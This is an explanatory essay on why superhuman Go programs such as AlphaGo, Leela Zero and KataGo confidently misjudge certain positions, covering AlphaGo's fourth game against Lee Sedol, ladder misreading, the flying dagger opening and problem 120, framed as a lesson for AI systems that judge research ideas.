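# Confident misjudgments by superhuman Go programs, and what they imply for learned research judgment

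## How does a Go program judge a position, and what counts as a confident misjudgment?

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Computers played it poorly for decades, but in March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Today's programs are stronger. KataGo, a publicly available program that David Wu released in 2019, beats the best human players by a wide margin in normal play.

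Superhuman Go programs still badly misjudge certain positions. They output a 99% chance of winning when they are losing, and they repeat the error when the same kind of position recurs. An amateur who knows what kind of position to aim for can beat KataGo.

People outside Go care about these misjudgments because of research taste, the ability to judge, before anyone does the work, which research questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. A person or machine with research taste can drop most bad ideas without running the experiments. People usually compare this ability to a Go program's value network, which takes a position and outputs the estimated probability of winning from it. Both predict early, and with little effort, how a long and laborious process will end, and both learn to do so from how earlier cases ended. The worry is that if value networks are confidently wrong about some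 positions, AI systems trained to judge research ideas may be confidently wrong about novel directions, meaning lines of research with few or no close precedents in their training data. Judging whether that follows requires knowing how a Go program arrives at its estimate.

### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, Black first. Stones never move to another point. A liberty is an empty point horizontally or vertically next to a stone, so a lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four (American Go Association, short rules). Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players may not recreate an earlier position, which stops them from taking and retaking the same stone forever, a situation called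 ko.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still die, because the opponent can fill every liberty outside it and then take the last one by playing in the eye. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone in just one of them has no liberties and captures nothing. A group is alive if it has two eyes or can make them. It is dead if it cannot escape capture, but players often leave dead stones on the board because neither side gains by using moves to capture or save them. So calling a group dead is usually a prediction, and a program has to estimate such outcomes.

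Sometimes two neighbouring enemy groups both lack two eyes, and each side races to fill the other's liberties. In a simple race, counting liberties is enough to tell who will win. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five against four wins even if its owner moves second. A single liberty can therefore decide whether a group of thirty stones lives, a swing of about sixty points, and two boards that differ by one stone can have opposite winners.

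The game ends when both players pass consecutively. Each side scores its stones on the board plus its territory, the empty points that it alone surrounds. White also gets a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points. If all 361 points have an owner, Black needs 185 to win. Human players agree on which stones are dead. Programs in training can't do this, so they use the rules in Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* (2014), or a close variant, under which a computer can score any final board.

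### Two networks and a search

In principle, every Go position has a true value, which is the player who wins if both sides play perfectly, but nobody can compute it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, or roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences. AlphaGo reduces this search in two ways, using a neural network for each.

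The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play, so the program can concentrate on a handful of moves out of 250. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop looking ahead after some number of moves. AlphaGo's value network gave this estimate as a number between −1 and +1 rather than a probability, which is the same information on another scale. AlphaGo used two separate networks. Later programs use a single network with two outputs, which can still be called the policy network and the value network.

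Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short, combines the policy and value networks to look ahead through a series of visits. Each visit starts from the position on the board and follows moves that earlier visits have tried. At every turn it favours moves that have scored well so far, and also moves that the policy network rates highly but that have had few visits. When the visit reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the search averages that score into the record of every move that led there. Once the search has used its allotted visits, the program normally plays the move that received the most.

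At the end of each visit, AlphaGo also played a very fast, crude game to the finish and gave the result equal weight with the value network's score. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped these games and relied on the value network alone.

Search makes Go programs much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins three games in four. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman somewhere past 128 visits per move. But search relies almost entirely on the policy and value networks. A move with a tiny policy probability gets few visits or none. Unless a line reaches the end of the game, its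 score is an average of value network outputs, including any errors in them.

### How the networks learn

AlphaGo's training had three stages. First, the policy network learned to imitate people from about 30 million positions in games that strong amateurs played on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous program. In the second stage, called self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

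The third stage produced the value network. Silver and colleagues first trained it on whole human games, but successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on others. They replaced the human games with 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. To get variety, they let the human-imitating network play up to a random point, inserted one random legal move, and had the stronger network play out the rest. Only the position straight after the random move went into the data. The two errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was memorising very little. The version that played Lee Sedol learned over several rounds from better games, which the full program played quickly using its search.

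AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. It chose every move in its training games with a tree search of 1,600 visits. The policy network learned to predict which moves the search would choose, and the value network learned to predict who would win. A stronger network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, the first run produced a program that won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A longer run, with a larger network, used 29 million games.

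For both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero the value network's training loss on one position is the squared error

$$L = (z - v)^2$$

where $v$ is the network's output and $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. KataGo follows the AlphaGo Zero recipe but uses log loss. With $p$ for the estimated probability of winning, and $y$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it is

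$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

up to a constant factor. Either formula rewards honesty on average. If the network cannot tell a certain set of positions apart, and the player to move won a fraction $q$ of them in the training games, then the output that minimises the expected loss is $p = q$, or $v = 2q - 1$ on the other scale.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted to do all this with less computation. The original KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using 4.2 million games. Wu thought the bottleneck was that the value network gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game". So KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, so it can learn where on the board it went wrong as well as that it lost. Wu also deliberately varied the games, with different board sizes and rules,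 handicaps, and a small share of strange openings. KataGo has since continued training on volunteers' computers, and the network that Wang and colleagues examined had learned from 56.6 million games.

### What the result of a game is a result of

Go offers nearly ideal conditions for learning to judge. The rules are exact, and the program can simulate any move without error. A computer can determine the winner of every finished game by counting, so labeling a game doesn't require experts to agree or take years. Generating more data requires only electricity and hardware.

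However, the label records the result of a game between two copies of the program, not the position's true value. According to the AlphaGo paper, one would ideally train the network to predict the result under perfect play, but in practice one can only use the result under the strongest policy available.

Suppose White could kill a big black group, but only by a sequence that neither copy of the program ever tries in self-play. The group then survives to the final count, Black wins, and every such game is labeled "Black won". A value network that outputs 99% for Black has learned correctly from this data, and ten million more such games would only raise that estimate. Both AlphaGo Zero and KataGo add random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search so that the search sometimes tries unusual moves. This helps when one unusual move is enough to reveal a gain, but much less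 when the refutation takes several in a row.

The training data also depends, to a smaller degree, on how a program handles hopeless games. AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its lost training games to save time, so the labels for those games relied on its own estimate of who would win. As a check, Silver and colleagues played a tenth of the games to the end, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won. Wu has KataGo play every game to the end, which gives cleaner labels. But when the losing side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns, KataGo starts recording fewer of the positions, down to one in ten as the estimate approaches zero. This is sensible because most such positions really are decided, but it means that KataGo collects the least data where it is most certain.

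### What a confident misjudgment is

A program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning should still lose one time in a hundred, so a single loss after such an estimate doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. From here on, a "confident misjudgment" means an estimate close to 0 or 1 that is wrong in the same way across a whole class of positions. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for errors that recur across a class. If a program's 99% estimates were accurate, and three unrelated games reached the same kind of position with that estimate, the program would lose all three only once in a million tries.

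KataGo is trained with log loss, which penalizes such errors. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the penalty for a 99% forecast that fails is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A 50% forecast is penalized 0.7 nats whichever way the game goes. Under AlphaGo's squared error, the penalties for the same two forecasts are 3.9 and 1, and the maximum is 4, whereas a failed 99.99% forecast is penalized 9.2 nats under log loss. KataGo's training is therefore harsher on false certainty than AlphaGo's, but KataGo still shows it. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent, and followed KataGo's estimates through the games. In games that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed late, often one move before the adversary captured a huge ring-shaped group.

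Training doesn't eliminate these misjudgments partly because they are too rare to affect the average loss much. Suppose such positions decide one game in a thousand. At 4.6 nats each, they add 0.0046 to the average loss. If the average was 0.400, a network that judged them all correctly would lower it to about 0.395, a change nobody would notice on a training curve. Yet the original network's accuracy on these positions is zero. Wang and colleagues describe this as the gap between average-case and worst-case performance. They chose Go partly because the gap should be small there, since the program trains against an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

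That opponent is the program itself, however, and the tests of new networks have the same limitation. A new AlphaGo Zero network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current one before it could replace it in generating self-play games. In the original KataGo run, a new network had to win 100 out of 200. If the old and new networks share a blind spot, neither can deliberately steer the game toward it, so the match won't reveal it.

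Even one game in a thousand, out of 56.6 million, is 56,600 games. With correct labels, that is plenty to learn from, since log loss penalizes each confident error heavily. For a confident misjudgment to survive that much training, the positions must be far rarer than one in a thousand, the labels must share the error, or something about the network must make the relevant feature of the board hard to compute.

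### Overlooked moves and overvalued positions

Either network can make the error. An overlooked move is a strong move that the search hardly examines because the policy network gives it too low a probability. An overvalued position is a losing position that the value network scores as winning.

Lee Sedol's most famous move against AlphaGo had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*. Wu notes that when the value network rates all moves equally, the search distributes visits roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then get 0.16 of a visit in a search of 1,600, which in practice means none. A policy network that spreads probability over more moves makes this less likely. The AlphaGo team found that their search worked better with the network that imitated humans than with the stronger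 self-play version. They guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play narrows the network towards a single best one.

An overlooked move is easier to correct than an overvalued position. Once someone shows the program the move, or a longer search finds it, a sound value network will score the resulting position as bad. If the network overvalues the position, showing the program the right move may change nothing, because the same faulty network scores the positions that follow. The search then has to reach the capture before the estimate changes.

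The two errors can also combine. Wu saw a mild form of this in informal tests of KataGo's training. Random noise would lead the search to try a good move, but the value network would initially score it poorly, and the search would soon drop it. He responded by guaranteeing any such move a minimum number of visits. The big black group shows the worse form. As long as both copies miss the killing sequence, self-play keeps labelling the position as won for Black, and the value network learns to overvalue it. If the search then tries the first move of the sequence, the value network still scores the resulting position as won for Black, and the search spends its visits elsewhere.

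## What did AlphaGo get wrong in the fourth game against Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match with Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016, because of the most famous misjudgment by a Go program. It had already won the match by taking the first three games. Lee, playing White, took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre, which he planned to break into at the last minute. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match, said in an interview the next day that Lee had been trying this strategy without success since the second game (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). By move 77 it seemed to be failing again, and Lee would lose unless he could break into the centre.

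### From the wedge to resignation

Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed in the one-point gap between two enemy stones. apetresc (2016) posted the position on a Go forum the same day, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. The wedge stood at L11 (letters name the columns and numbers the rows), between black stones at K11 and M11. It had two liberties, or adjacent empty points, at L12 above and L10 below. AlphaGo, playing Black, could have played L10 and threatened to capture the stone on the next move, but it played K10, one point to the left. White's stones in the centre eventually broke out, AlphaGo followed with a run of poor moves, and it resigned after move 180.

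During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the value network's output was around 70%, and that the output "dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). So for eight moves, four by each side, AlphaGo's estimate still favoured Black in a position that Hassabis considered already spoiled.

Game four doesn't count as a confident misjudgment, because AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70%, well short of 99%, and because one game is not a class of positions. A program whose 70% estimates are accurate should still lose three such games in ten. The game is still worth examining because it shows how the policy network, the search and the value network can each contribute to one mistake, and because DeepMind had evidence from other games that such mistakes recurred.

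### Did the wedge actually work?

Where AlphaGo went wrong depends on whether Black, its side, was still winning after Lee's move 78. The move's reputation suggests it was not. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, reportedly called the move divine, and Google DeepMind still gives its nickname as "God's Touch". Redmond called it brilliant on the day.

Professionals who studied the position for longer mostly decided that the wedge fails against the best reply. Garlock reports that Redmond was convinced by the next morning that it didn't work. Members of the forum collected other verdicts. Kim Myungwan, a professional of the top rank, found no good continuation for White after Black L10, and neither did the Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue. An Younggil, another professional, published what he took to be Black's strongest line, which starts with L10. He also said he hadn't seen L10 while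 watching the game, so the right answer was hard for strong humans to find too.

A forum member passed on a dissenting analysis in which White gives up on breaking out and uses the threat to gain elsewhere, taking about ten points off Black's territory at the top and making about fifteen on the right. White would then be in some difficulty but could still win. Another member had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then among the strongest players in China, had found lines that favoured Lee. Solomon, in the same thread, checked their broadcasts and found that neither had covered L10.

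Solomon also argued that the wedge wasn't a bluff. Even if it fails against perfect play, it may have been the best move available to a player who was behind, because it was the hardest to answer. This fits Lee's account at the press conference, where he said he had searched for another move and couldn't find one, and that the praise puzzled him.

Later Go programs tend to agree with the professionals. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), which reviews the game with KataGo, shows Black keeping a comfortable lead in the continuation. The evidence from Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaGo Zero recipe, is more mixed. In 2018, an amateur had an early version search for White's move, and it never considered the wedge in about five million visits. With the wedge on the board, it replied at K10, as AlphaGo had, even after a million visits. It then followed the game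 until move 83, where it chose a different move for Black. When it played both sides from there, Black won.

That last result raises the possibility that K10 was a poor move but not yet a losing one, and that AlphaGo made the losing mistake at move 83 or later. If so, a 70% estimate at move 79 was reasonable, and the misjudgment was briefer than Hassabis's account implies. But the test can't settle this, because Leela Zero chose the moves for both colours, and any winning line for White that it couldn't find would never have come up. The reply at K10 is more informative, because a separately trained program made the same choice as AlphaGo two years later. This suggests that the position is difficult for this kind of program in general, not just for AlphaGo in that game.

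### Which part of the program failed

DeepMind put the chance of a human playing Lee's move 78 at 1 in 10,000. Google's post on the result of the match gave that figure, and said that AlphaGo's own move 37 in game two had the same chance "of being played by a human". The popular explanation for AlphaGo's loss is that it gave Lee's move this low probability, but retellings often drop the reference to a human. The number estimates how likely a person was to choose the move, not how good the move was. It was probably also close to the probability that AlphaGo's search started from, since the team guided the search with a policy network that had learned from human games. It is best read as an order of magnitude, because two unrelated moves are unlikely to share an exact figure.

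The low probability AlphaGo gave Lee's wedge can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo found and played move 37 despite giving it the same one-in-ten-thousand probability. Its search returns more often to moves that score well on their first few visits. According to Okun's report on a talk that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave in China in 2017, the version that played Lee searched 100,000 moves a second. That is 6 million a minute, and one ten-thousandth of 6 million is 600, so AlphaGo may well have looked at the wedge a few hundred times before Lee played it. If it did, the value network didn't score the wedge highly enough for the search to explore it further.

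The low probability that the policy network gave move 78 stopped mattering directly once Lee had played it, because AlphaGo's next search began from the position with the wedge on the board. But it meant that AlphaGo had prepared less for the move. A program can reuse the part of its earlier search that follows the opponent's actual move, and members of the forum pointed out that an unexpected move leaves little to reuse. A chart of thinking times, posted in the thread where Solomon defended the wedge, shows that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and took longer only at move 87, when the estimate had dropped.

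More time at move 79 might not have helped AlphaGo much. It searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position closer to the trouble, but by Hassabis's account its estimate of its winning chances stayed high until about move 87. If the only fault had been that the refutation lay slightly too far ahead, the estimate would probably have started falling as the game approached it. The delay suggests that the value network was also scoring the positions along the way too favourably for Black.

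If the professionals are right that Black was winning after move 78, the value network was correct to favour Black in that position, however surprising Lee's move was. AlphaGo would instead have misjudged the positions after its own reply. To choose K10 over L10, the search must have rated K10 at least as highly, which means it overvalued the positions that followed. An overlooked move may have contributed. If the policy network gave White's best follow-up a low probability, the search would have averaged over many weaker White moves, and K10 would have looked safe. Hassabis's two figures can't show whether this happened, because they describe the value network's output and not which White moves the search examined.

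Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, suggested the same two possible causes in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. A member of the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* copied out his slide. The first possibility was a horizon effect, in which a program stops searching just before it would discover a problem, because the answer was too deep in the tree. The second was a weak value network, with too few similar positions in its training set. Huang put a question mark after both. The two are compatible, because a value network that knows the type of position can make up for a search that stops early, and a deep enough search can correct a bad value network, so AlphaGo needed only one of them to work.

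"Too deep" needs qualifying. Silver said in 2017 that this version looked up to about 50 moves ahead, and the estimate fell only eight moves after the mistake. The search could easily go eight moves deep along lines it rated likely, but a line with several unlikely-looking moves is much harder to follow that far, because each such move reduces the number of visits to the positions after it.

### How much one game can show

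Several explanations fit game four alone. Lee offered two that day. According to The Korea Times (2016), he told reporters that AlphaGo seemed to have more difficulty with Black than with White, and that it showed "some kind of bug" in unexpected positions. The loss supports both explanations equally, since AlphaGo was playing Black and also faced an unexpected move. The first is weaker, though, because AlphaGo had won game two with Black.

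Silver's evidence that the fault was recurring came from games before the match. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode in 2020, he said the team had found that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what they called a "delusion", a hole in its knowledge that lasted for tens of moves. Without a delusion it seemed to play far beyond any human, and with one it played far worse. Silver therefore predicted a score of 4–1. At that rate, five games would contain one delusion on average. The prediction was correct, but this only weakly supports the rate, since five games would produce exactly one delusion about 41% of the time and none about 33% of the time. Silver didn't say how many earlier games there were or whether the delusions occurred in similar positions, so those games don't establish that AlphaGo failed across one definable class of positions.

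The team also could not say in advance where AlphaGo's weaknesses were. On the day of the loss, Silver said in a statement published by beSUCCESS that because AlphaGo learns from self-play, it is hard to know when and where weaknesses will occur, and that internal testing alone has trouble finding them. The team knew roughly how often AlphaGo went wrong, but it learned of this example only from the game against Lee.

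Game five shows how easily people can make the opposite mistake. AlphaGo, now playing White, made an exchange at move 58 that left one of its own groups dead. Silver recalled on the podcast that the team was convinced AlphaGo was suffering from a second delusion, and changed its mind only in the last few moves. Fan Hui, the European champion, later reviewed the program's data for *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou). He found that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had hardly moved when the group died. The estimate had passed 70% by move 68 and reached 84% by move 90, and AlphaGo won after 280 moves. Fan wrote that the exchange was foolish from a human point of view, but that the dead stones turned out to be useful later.

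In two consecutive games, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at around 70% while strong players thought it had just blundered. The players were right in game four and wrong in game five. When experts dispute a steady estimate, the disagreement looks the same whichever side is right, until the game is nearly over or someone works through the position afterwards.

### The reported repair

Huang's slide ended with the claim that the problem was fixed in the latest version. According to the forum member who took notes, AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly, apparently mostly because the team had trained it more. Someone in the audience at Leiden asked how many similar weaknesses were left, which can't be determined from a correct answer in one known position.

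Silver argued on the podcast that enough training should remove delusions wherever the program started. If the program expects to win from a position and then loses, the loss shows that it misjudged the position, and the next round of training corrects the estimate. This argument is sound for errors that self-play exposes, but it doesn't cover positions that self-play never reaches or winning lines that neither copy of the program tries.

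There is good evidence that training did remove most of the delusions that professionals could run into. A later version, AlphaGo Master, learned from games its predecessors had played against themselves, and won 60 games in a row against top professionals. If it had still lost one game in five to a delusion, the chance of such a streak would have been about 1.5 in a million.

Other programs seem to have had the problem for longer. When Lee retired in 2019, he again attributed his win to a bug and said the Chinese program Fine Art still had a similar one. Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as saying that Fine Art could give human players a two-stone head start and hardly ever lose, but that when it did lose, "it loses in a strange way".

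## Why did strong Go networks misread ladders, and what other blind spots were known?

Silver argued that enough self-play removes a program's delusions, and ladders should be an easy case. They are common, and people learn about them in their first lessons, so a program that plays millions of games against itself ought to master them early. Yet superhuman programs went on misreading ladders for years. (To read a sequence, in Go, is to work it out before playing it.)

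### How a ladder works

A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. A ladder begins when the attacker puts a stone in atari and the defender adds a stone at its last liberty, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the group in atari again, and the defender extends to the other. The chase zigzags along a diagonal, with attacking stones on both sides. At the edge of the board, the defender's next stone doesn't gain a second liberty, and the attacker captures the whole group.

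A single defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, reverses the result. When the running group reaches it, it gains an extra liberty, so the attacker's next move no longer gives atari and the group escapes. The attacker is left with a long line of weak stones. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether starting the ladder is the best move or a disastrous one.

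A ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a series of experiments that xela, an Australian amateur, posted on a Go forum. Beginners normally can't read nearly that far ahead, but they can trace a ladder's zigzag with a finger and see what it hits, because each side has only one sensible move at every step. Experienced players skip the tracing. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn describes their shortcut, the rule of six, which is to look for stones on the six diagonal lines ahead of the ladder.

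### Why a network finds it hard

Most Go networks have been convolutional. Each layer updates its numbers for a point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. In Leela Zero, each block has two such layers, so information can move at most two points per block (Du, 2023, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*). Crossing the board takes 18 steps, or nine blocks, so a five-block network can't connect a ladder in one corner with a stone in the opposite corner, however long it trains.

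Besides having enough blocks, the network has to learn a rule for reading ladders. One member of MikeKyle's thread suggested that the rule might be to find the closest stone along each diagonal, note its colour, and compare it with the closest stone on the next diagonal. Several layers have to compute and pass on the intermediate results. The network must also learn this four times, once for each direction a ladder can run, because rotational symmetry isn't built into its design. Facebook AI (2019) thought that its own program probably learned ladders by brute force, one length at a time, and couldn't generalise from individual examples as people do.

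The training games make this harder. Strong players rarely play ladders out, because the defender plays elsewhere if the ladder works and the attacker never starts it if it doesn't. As a program improves, the ladders it starts in self-play mostly work. A network that can't detect the breaker will then learn that ladders usually favour the attacker, which is true in its training games but not in the positions where the judgment matters. Unlike the labels for the big black group, the labels here are correct, but the sample contains too few failed ladders.

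Uberdude, a strong British amateur, recalled in xela's thread that Leela Zero at one stage tended to play as if ladders worked, while Facebook's program tended to play as if they didn't. These are impressions rather than measurements, but we would expect similar programs to show opposite habits if their networks relied on past results instead of reading the board.

In January 2018, forum members argued about whether self-play could correct the error at all, after Uberdude, in *Leela Zero Stuck*, pointed to a game in which Leela Zero got into ladder trouble against a human. Bill Spight suggested that "mutual blindness" might keep the two copies from ever playing a ladder out. Another member, moha, replied that a player who is behind has a reason to gamble on an unread ladder, so self-play should produce some. Programs did eventually learn simple ladders from self-play, which favours moha's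 view. A ladder is much easier to find by chance than a killing sequence of several strange moves, because each move in a ladder is obvious on its own.

### Late learning and lasting mistakes

The original AlphaGo's programmers gave it two inputs that marked ladder captures and escapes, so it didn't have to learn ladders from scratch. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders only "much later in training", after many subtler ideas.

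Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, released a test suite of difficult ladder positions along with Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a public reimplementation of DeepMind's method. A passage of the paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* describes how the network did on 100 such positions during training. Its ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, stayed fixed, but it got worse after each reduction in the rate and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 visits to 6,400 reduced these mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

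Leela Zero's networks grew from 5 blocks to 40 during the project. xela tested seven of them on two versions of the same corner fight, giving each network 2,000 visits per position. In both versions, White can start a ladder towards the upper right. In the first, the ladder works, and starting it is White's only good move. In the second, black stones in the upper right break the ladder, so starting it is a mistake.

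| Leela Zero network | Blocks | Policy probability of the ladder when it works | Policy probability when it fails | Visits to the failing ladder | Played the failing ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
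| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

In every network up to 20 blocks, the policy network gave the ladder nearly the same probability whether it worked or not. The breaking stones were 12 rows away, out of range of a five-block network but within range of the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks, so limited range doesn't explain why the larger ones failed. Only the 40-block network gave the ladder a much lower probability when the stones broke it, 3% instead of 97%.

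The smallest networks avoided the failing ladder for other reasons. Network 45 favored C3 in both positions, so it was right in the second mostly by luck. Networks 57 and 91 switched to another move after about 500 visits to the ladder showed that it failed.

The three middle networks were later and larger, but their searches stopped following the ladder too soon. In network 116's search, the policy network gave Black's correct reply, running from the atari, a probability of only 6%, and the move got 34 visits. Those visits followed the ladder for a few steps, to a position where the value network still overestimated White's chance of winning at 79%, and the search went elsewhere. Over 90% of its visits went to a losing idea, although an estimate of 79% isn't extreme enough to count as a confident misjudgment.

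The value network could also be wrong until the end of a ladder. When network 91 read out the working ladder, it still gave Black a 69% chance of winning with one move left, even though a long chain of black stones was about to die. After White's last move, the estimate switched to 100% for White.

### What the largest network learned

Network 258's correct answer doesn't prove that it could read ladders. Uberdude objected that it might have learned only that a black stone in the upper right is bad for a ladder heading there. He suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changed when the breaker stopped working.

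Dave Sigaty, another forum member, found a failure in the even later network 266. He let White start the working ladder and then had Black play at P15, which breaks the ladder and also threatens White's corner. The network's preferred reply for White defended the corner and left the ladder broken. In 1.3 million visits, the search looked at Black's escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape himself, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 visits, so the program had overlooked the move rather than overvalued the position.

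Du examined how a 40-block Leela Zero network, the largest type, judges ladders internally. The test used 50 pairs of boards, each pair with one board that had a ladder breaker and one that didn't, and varied where the ladder began and where the breaker stood. On average, the policy network gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Because the positions varied, the result partly answers Uberdude's objection.

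To find the responsible components, Du used activation patching. This means running the network on a board without a breaker, replacing some of its internal numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker, and measuring how far the output moves. The network keeps 256 sets of numbers, called channels, each with one value per point of the board. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks, which is 1,805 numbers out of several million, produced 79.9% of the full change in output. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

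Channel 118 responds to ladder breakers whether or not there is a ladder. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the policy network's output changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. The channel also settled about as early as it could, given how fast information travels through the network's blocks. Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics and doesn't play the ladder out internally. Some channels seemed to trace the ladder, but patching them had no effect on the decision.

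A heuristic like this is closer to the rule of six than to reading out the ladder. It can work well for a lone breaker, which is what Du tested, but still fail when the breaker comes from a threat elsewhere on the board, as in Sigaty's position. Du studied only the policy network and mainly one ladder direction, although collaborators found similar early channels for the other three.

### KataGo's shortcut

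Wu describes how ordinary code outside KataGo's network works out which stones the attacker can capture by continuous atari, then gives the network the results as inputs. These inputs mark stones caught in ladders now and on the previous two turns, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. KataGo also averages some of its internal values over the whole board at several stages, because convolution alone has a "limited perceptual radius".

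Wu removed all the hand-made inputs at once to test their value, including those for liberties and permanently safe areas, along with two small rules about passing. Training then took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The experiment didn't isolate the ladder inputs, and it measured overall strength rather than ladder mistakes. But in Sigaty's position, a 15-block KataGo network found the right idea within 252 visits, while a much larger Leela Zero network had failed after 1.3 million.

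The inputs cover only ladders that work in the position being evaluated. If the defender can create a breaker several moves later, the search has to find those moves first. This may explain a failure that sunshower reported in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* in December 2021. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time suggested a losing move that relied on a ladder that didn't work, even after more than 500,000 visits. The final network of KataGo's previous training run handled the position correctly. Sunshower had first seen the error months earlier and waited to see whether training would correct it.

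Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". He said he would see whether the position could be used in training. Sunshower asked whether further training might introduce new blind spots. The position shows that a network can be rated higher overall and still do worse on something an earlier network got right, although one example can't establish a general tendency.

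Another option is to change the network's structure. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million human games. One was fully convolutional, and the other had three Transformer blocks, which let every point on the board exchange information directly with every other point. The researchers then froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict from its internal numbers whether a laddered stone would escape. On 166,500 test ladders, half of which were escapes, the convolutional network reached 59.15% accuracy and the mixed network 80.01%. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the convolutional network may have known more about ladders than a score near 50% suggests. The gap supports the explanation that distance is a large part of the problem, though 80% is still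 poor for a task with an exact solution.

### The flying dagger

Mi Yuting's flying dagger is an opening sequence that is difficult because it has many complicated and unusual variations. It is played in one corner, so it doesn't require information to cross the board. In January 2021, Wu, writing as lightvector, said in *Flying dagger tesujis* that it might be more complex than the most notorious older corner openings, and that some lines were "outright blind spots" even for AI programs.

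To fix this, he changed where training games began. According to KataGo's release page *Experimental Neural Nets*, some networks trained with 5–10% outside material, including positions from human games. Some of these positions served only as starting points for self-play. Others came with a hint, a move that might be unexpectedly good, which the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still generated all the moves and results. The page said the new networks would hopefully understand the flying dagger significantly better.

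*Adversarial policies in Go*, from the research group FAR AI, includes a game in which the professional Ryan Li opened with the flying dagger against a later Transformer network. FAR AI had trained the network without KataGo's hand-made positions, and thought the old weakness had reappeared. This is only one game and a rough comparison, but it suggests that a network without those positions doesn't reliably learn the sequence, even when its structure handles distance well.

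### A week on problem 120

The *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its problem 120 the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the final score under perfect play. The position contains races between huge groups in which a single liberty matters, and some early choices affect play a hundred moves later. Earlier programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

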